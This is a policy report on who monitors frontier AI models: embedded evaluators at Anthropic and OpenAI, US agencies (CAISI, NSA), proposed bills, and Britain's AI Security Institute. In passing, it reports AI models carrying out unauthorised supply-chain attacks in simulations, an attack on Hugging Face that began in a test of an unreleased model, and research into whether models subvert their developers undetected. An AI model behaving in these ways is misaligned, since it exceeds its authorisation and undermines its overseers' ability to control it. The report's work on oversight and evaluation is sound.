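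By October METR was investigating the Anthropic incident as well. METR was an understandable choice, since few groups have the necessary skill and it had just done similar work at OpenAI. But a single nonprofit has now investigated incidents at both companies, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and assessed both companies' models. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it will probably affect all of this work.

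### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development. As a start, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and days later OpenAI said they should have editorial independence.

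In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story that appeared in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

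Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its hardware, and have about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, and that METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work.

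Anthropic has set up three levels of access for its evaluators, and only METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable until it gets more access.

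OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

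These terms give the assessors less access than an employee would have. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will limit Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and to employees OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can suggest other people to talk to. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

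Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme worth having, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

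The four main arrangements since July differ mostly in how much the developer controls what comes out:

| Arrangement | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | Transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | Six days | OpenAI could redact; the investigators could say whether it mattered |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents, some technical staff | Three weeks | Broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
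| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | From October 2026 | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and employees | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence and decline to confirm what staff said |

Formal access is of little use to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. Before announcing its programme, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said that former colleagues now feared having their phones searched for messages to outsiders, which OpenAI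 disputed.

Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right. The effect on the remaining staff may be similar either way, since an employee unsure what the rules allow can avoid risk by saying nothing. A monitor inside the company therefore needs protection for the people who speak to it, as well as office space and access to the company's systems.

### Who picks, pays and dismisses the auditor

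On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One clause, quoted by CNBC, encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord has no clear instructions for how such audits should work, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, agree on the fee and end the partnership.

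According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise from September. Four short assessments would not fulfil that promise of employee-like access, but they may well satisfy the Accord, which is a weaker commitment.

Payment varies among the new evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide reported that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine, and Clubic reports that, under the same policy, they should not depend on it financially or operationally.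 Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could hurt a partnership it hopes to profit from.

Other evaluators have objected to such ties, arguing in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. RBC-Ukraine reported that more than 200 people have signed a letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

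OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may improve OpenAI's models, but it is a weak substitute for an assessment designed to inform the public.

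State legislators have proposed giving some of these decisions to government. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 all address private auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about them. Either approach could keep out an incompetent or dishonest auditor. But neither California bill, as introduced, went as far as the Gujarat trial, in which the plants could not choose or pay their auditors.

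### Why the companies want to keep control

The companies' best argument is that they know the most. OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user retrained it, and asked outsiders to review its methods. It said such work needs equipment and expertise that hardly exist outside the major developers. OpenAI changed its experiments in response to some of the reviewers' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. But the reviewers were still judging experiments that OpenAI had designed and run.

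Companies can also act faster than outsiders. A developer can examine a model while it is still in training, and it needs nobody's permission to stop a test. The events of June and July weaken but do not refute this argument, because speed is useful only if the monitor is willing to interrupt its own company's work. OpenAI could have stopped its hacking tests within minutes of the first alert, faster than any agency could have, but it let them continue.

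Security is a more serious concern, because every outsider with deep access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators may also work for rival companies, so Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR.

But security mostly justifies rules about how evaluators work. At OpenAI in July and August, METR and Redwood used company devices that never left the building, and an employee accompanied them. Protecting the weights is not a reason to let a company choose which employees an evaluator may interview, or to stop evaluators from revealing that the company has removed something from their report. Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the details of how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable property and the best evidence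 of why the model misbehaves.

Critics of the present arrangements object that evaluators such as METR and Apollo have only the rights the companies grant them. They do not usually claim that the evaluators are dishonest. Korbak said that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. Such a job also has an end date, so if Apollo publishes an embarrassing report, OpenAI can let the four months run out and offer the next assessment to someone else, without having to dismiss Apollo.

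## The American contest between a civilian AI office and the NSA

METR and Apollo see only what AI companies agree to show them. A government could demand more, but the American government has so far also relied on developers to agree to give it access. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and the NSA, in the Defense Department, are both candidates to do the testing. During 2026 CAISI lost much of its role, some of it to the NSA and apparently more to the White House.

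### An office without a law behind it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public access to the results or cover every frontier developer. The Trump administration gave the institute its current name in June 2025. It has continued testing and has completed more than 40 evaluations.

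Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund is spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Even so, CAISI is reputed to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models.

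No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so officials can change its leadership, work and publications without asking Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

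CAISI's public reports stopped in June. The instruction to stop them is known only from news reports, but the halt itself is publicly visible, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had happened. One piece of joint work appeared in October, when the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first test to come out of Scale's partnership with CAISI. A published test is useful to other agencies, but it does not replace CAISI's assessments of particular models.

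### Section 3 of the June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. Most of the order is about defending computer networks, but Section 3 covers the testing of new models.

Three officials share the job of writing the tests: the Treasury secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps defend government and industry networks. They must consult several others, including the Commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

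These officials develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then has the NSA's director decide whether a model is covered. He has to consult the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, along with the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other defence officials. He does not have to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, so the department has a right to advise on the test but not on the decision.

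It is not entirely clear whether the director determines only the threshold or also whether each model crosses it. Read strictly, the phrase refers only to the threshold, but most commentators, including Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, think it covers both. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" for a ruling on their model and does not name the NSA, so on the strict reading another agency could apply the threshold. In practice, the agency that sets a secret threshold is probably the only one that can say with confidence whether a model has passed it.

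A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together for early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. The 30 days may therefore end well before the public receives the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, dropped his opposition to the order once the period was cut to 30.

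Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum and has no rule for what happens if the testers run out of time or find something alarming. It also gives this access to the government as a whole, so nothing in the text prevents CAISI from testing the same model at the same time as the NSA.

The last part of section 3 rules out using that section to require a licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This protects developers less than it may seem to, because it doesn't limit the government's other powers. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's director has no appeal under the order. Agencies must also do all of this within their existing budgets.

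### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other powers. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most capable model, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

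The shutdown and Anthropic's account of it are public, but the reasons for it are less certain. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the letter is not officially public and that its contents come from Bloomberg's reporting. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Nobody has established whether a third party checked the claim. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected retaliation.

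The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on a 2018 export-control law, but when a foreigner uses a model that runs on American servers, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power.

Neither of the government's testing systems had much influence on the decision. The classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced anyone. Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders shaped the decision. CAISI had no authority to act on its evidence, and its department, which did have authority, may have had no independently checked evidence.

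Critics of a new AI agency say that companies would capture it or that politicians would misuse it. Rasser argues that capture already happened in June, when the government withdrew one company's product on the unverified word of another. He is right that having no agency did not prevent this. Whether an agency would do better depends on its design.

### From an unpublished framework to the White House

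Officials had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). By then the White House was already steering releases informally. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had gone through a two-week restricted release, and roughly 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria.

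DiMolfetta reported that the White House also told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exclusion is odd because testing before release matters more for these models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied, so the only chance to act on a test result is before release.

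On 29 September, the day AI executives signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump also signed an order telling agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most people outside government still use the old name.

Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, so none of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

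The White House has released few details about the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that gives the Force 120 days to advise Trump and Wiles on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to report break-ins and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Its report, which Trump could keep private, is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

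The accounts of CAISI's move towards the White House come from anonymous sources. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. That would be about when the White House removed Burns.

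In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the request. The two accounts are broadly consistent, and the White House's own source defended the move in the first. But they differ on whether people would change jobs or only report to someone new, and nobody has published an order for either. The removal of Burns and the deletion from the website are much better established.

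If these reports are correct, CAISI still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but its findings go to people who work for the president. This resembles the hypothetical case of the minister who told the Office to send its reports to him alone. Some people think CAISI may gain money and attention by being closer to Trump. They may be right, since it has been easy to ignore at Commerce. But the president's staff would learn of an unwelcome finding first and could decide not to tell anyone else.

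### What each agency holds

| Part of custody | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; it has not named any developer taking part | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| Tests | Shares in writing the classified hacking benchmark and decides what counts as covered | Its own tests, in hacking and other fields |
| Records | Classified results, with no duty to publish | Its own assessments, unpublished since June |
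| Staff | Many specialists with security clearances | A small team with a strong reputation |
| Authority to act | No power to delay a release | No power to delay a release |

The NSA's control is strongest over the tests. Three departments are nominally writing them together, but the NSA's two partners are weak. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but not enough about AI. The NSA will therefore probably do most of the technical work.

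The NSA's access to models is less certain. Tim Kosiba, the deputy director who said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. DiMolfetta adds that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the testing programme was fully working.

Neither agency has the authority to stop a dangerous model. Commerce's export-control bureau used such a power in June, on uncertain legal grounds, and the White House can pressure any company that wants its goodwill. Developers who saw what happened to Anthropic may treat a voluntary request as an order. This makes the programme more effective than its text suggests, but also less predictable, because a company that resists does not know what the government will do or under which law.

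### For and against the NSA

A good test of hacking skill needs realistic targets. The NSA knows which software flaws foreign spies exploit, including some that have never become public, so a model cannot have learned them from its training data. Hickok opposes the arrangement but accepts that publishing such a test would tell adversaries which attacks the government can detect. NSA staff already have the clearances to compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about who might use them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that private testing firms lack the clearances and capacity to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

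These are good reasons to classify the questions, but not to hide how the system works. De Mooy compares the system with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length at which the rules applied but kept its assessment methods secret. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of hacking skill that lead to a review, how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. The order requires none of this. Hickok points out that it also does not require an unclassified summary to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

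Without such checks, the NSA's mistakes would be hard to notice. A threshold set too low would delay harmless models and waste the agency's time, while one set too high would let a dangerous model reach the public without safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) adds that developers cannot check whether the agency treats them and their rivals alike, so some may decide taking part is not worth the trouble. The agency could also stretch the threshold without anyone outside knowing, as the armed forces stretched the readiness exception for nuclear weapons.

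The agency also wants these models for itself. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the aim as getting the most advanced systems to soldiers and intelligence staff. The NSA's director is therefore supposed to both identify models with dangerous hacking skills and obtain them for his own agency. Kosiba's request for access could refer to either task, since "access" can mean testing an unreleased model or using a finished one.

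An agency that relies on a model has some reason to understand the model's dangers, especially if it runs on the agency's own networks. But the agency would lose a tool it relies on if its report led to the model's withdrawal. No public evidence shows that the NSA has held back a finding for this reason, though under the present rules such evidence probably wouldn't be public even if the NSA had done so.

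The order also covers only hacking. Its definition of a covered model leaves out the risks from biological and chemical weapons and from systems that escape their developers' control, and the NSA has no special claim to expertise in most of these.

### For and against CAISI

CAISI can test for a wider range of dangers than the NSA can, and it already has agreements with the five most important AI developers in the United States. People without clearances, such as university researchers, can also check its work and criticize tests they think are badly designed, at least when CAISI is free to publish. Foreign governments are more likely to rely on results they can read, and Hickok thinks very few of them would trust the NSA to certify the AI systems they use.

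CAISI's recent record is less impressive. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that Britain's institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some that the companies left out, but it has a sixth of the British institute's money and so has probably found fewer. No company or department is legally required to listen to it, which is why its tests could have so little effect in June.

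CAISI's civilian status has not kept it independent of politicians either. Its leaders serve at the pleasure of the Commerce secretary, whose department exists to promote economic growth and might not welcome a finding that delays a profitable product. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may find CAISI's tests useful, or it may prefer a weak monitor to a stronger one. If CAISI still published its assessments, outsiders could judge which explanation was more likely.

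The NSA has the better claim to write hacking tests that depend on classified knowledge, but only a weak claim to anything else. CAISI could run those tests with its own cleared staff, keep the results and report them to Congress. CAISI would have to understand the questions well enough to notice if they were wrong, as with any borrowed test.

### Proposals for a different arrangement

Several bills and proposals would change who tests models and who can act on the results.

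| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, with duties set by law | Nobody |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Nobody; companies could reject an auditor's advice |
| Federally funded research centres | The centres, using the classified benchmark | Nobody; the NSA's director would still decide what is covered |
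| Rasser's review agency | A new agency built around CAISI, with accredited evaluators | The agency, for a limited time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at that department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody; developers would report incidents | The Department of Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | In effect the NSA, within a deadline |

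The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest proposal. It would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which is the most that House budget rules allowed and about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work "a little bit better". A statute might also help the office recruit, and would make it harder to abolish, though nobody has tried to abolish it. The White House did remove CAISI's director and stop its reports. A law would prevent a repeat only if it gave the director a fixed term and required publication.

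The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Two unnamed people told Transformer that some members of Congress have discussed putting it in another department, such as Energy, State or War. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and supercomputers. A move to the War Department would end civilian custody.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move the office out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private auditors, and every frontier developer would need one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because of this provision. In July its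 sponsors put the rules on audits and incident reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Licensing would keep out unqualified auditors, but it would not necessarily make the qualified ones honest. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too, and their reports were unreliable while the plants they audited chose and paid them. CAISI could avoid this problem by assigning the auditors itself.

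The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which are nonprofit institutions that do long-term work for a government sponsor. A centre would run the classified tests and report whether a model exceeded each standard, fell short of it, or whether the results were inconclusive. The NSA's director would consider the report and make the final decision. The Federation estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million, two to five times CAISI's total funding for 2026.

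These centres could not take money from the developers they tested, so they would be well protected against capture by companies. They would be much less protected against politicisation, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work. Their main contribution would be a written record of their disagreement with the director when he was wrong. Congress would have to make sure that someone outside the department could read it.

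Rasser goes further than the others because he treats testing and authority as separate problems that Congress has to solve together. The agency he proposes would have fixed-term leaders, protected funding and a duty to give written findings. It would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. In an emergency it could finish a review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order, but it would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days, after independent validation. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and companies could go to court.

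This timetable would not necessarily have been faster in June, because a temporary order could have lasted longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. But someone independent would have checked Amazon's claim, and the remedy might have been a repair and some monitoring instead of a worldwide shutdown. Trump's dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board suggest that fixed terms may protect the agency less than Rasser hopes.

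Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico reported in October and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, and only a federal judge in Washington could then suspend the model. The danger would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or serious harm to more than 50 people. Companies could pay their evaluators, but the payment couldn't depend on the result. Requiring a judge would guard against another order like the one in June. But Anthropic wrote these terms for its own oversight, and they set a high bar for suspending its models. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

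### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can't pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Any new agency would need either Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

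Democrats also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with a Republican, Mike Lawler. The bill would make the NSA's reviews compulsory and extend them to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days to complete a review, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would give the NSA guaranteed access to models and authority over their release, as well as the job of testing them, which is far more than Trump's order gave it.

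Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, prefers the Department of Homeland Security. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written would probably not have applied to it.

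Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would leave stronger state laws in force and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Some states are already acting, including New York, which opened a testing programme at Binghamton University in November with more than 80 scientists and the state's own computing power. The White House cannot redirect the programme, but the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

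Congressional committees can act before any of these bills could become law, because a subpoena does not need the president's signature. They could demand the assessments CAISI has not published since June, ask its staff whom they report to, and question the NSA about its benchmark in closed session. Congress has not decided which committee would do this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they would lose some of their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses, like the one that questioned the Pentagon about nuclear custody in 1960. He lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not given his view.

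## Government monitoring in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union have each given the work of testing AI models to a civilian body, while Congress is still arguing over who should do it in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled testers but no legal powers. The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had strong legal powers since 2 August 2026 but has much less of a record in testing models.

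### A testing institute close to the prime minister

Britain founded AISI in November 2023, inside the department then responsible for science and technology. Andy Burnham abolished that department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. He could move AISI by announcement because no statute establishes it.

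The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also gives that department, AISI's parent, the job of spreading AI through the civil service. The department may therefore want to use a model that AISI is about to criticise. This is a milder version of the NSA's conflict of interest.

Funding has been less of a problem in Britain than in Washington. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing for AISI at £360 million. According to the Associated Press, CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would make AISI's budget about $80 million. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

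*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with attracting top technical people even though companies pay more. These people can easily find other work, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned after the July changes that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

Some of the staff come from the companies that AISI tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead governance work at OpenAI. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). This let AISI report its findings more directly to the prime minister, but made it somewhat less separate from politicians.

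### Access by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sees unreleased models because their developers agree to show them. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, according to the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that AISI was already receiving recent core models before release.

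Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it can measure everything a model can do. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Developers have acted on some of what AISI found. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led it to repair its systems or retrain its filters. But companies have their own reasons to fix such flaws, so these repairs are weak evidence of how they would respond if AISI found something that justified delaying a launch.

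In that situation AISI could not require the company to show it the model or hold back its release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the company and the government disagree about safety. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so even a British law might have to rely on their wanting to do business in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's early access has already been under threat.

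Narayan said in July that legislation might eventually follow. On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### What AISI publishes, and its ties to GCHQ

The AI Security Institute published about thirty posts in the first seven months of 2026. Some were routine announcements, but others assessed the hacking skills of named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute kept publishing after CAISI's own reports stopped in June. That summer, it published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, weaker at hacking than the leading American models.

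That result was comfortable for Washington, but AISI published a more awkward one on 28 September. It reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models had.

AISI also briefs ministers in private, so outsiders cannot tell how much it leaves unpublished. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and it published the letter the next day at his request. A prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private.

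AISI also has close ties to GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, served as AISI's interim director until August 2026. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. AISI has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks, on using AI for defence and on how to report flaws in AI safeguards.

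AISI remained a civilian institution under Beaumont, as the CIA did under its early military directors. But he returned to GCHQ afterwards, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A director who may go back to an intelligence agency has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Any influence GCHQ had did not stop AISI from publishing its assessments of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while he was in charge. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up AISI.

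### The tests of July 2026

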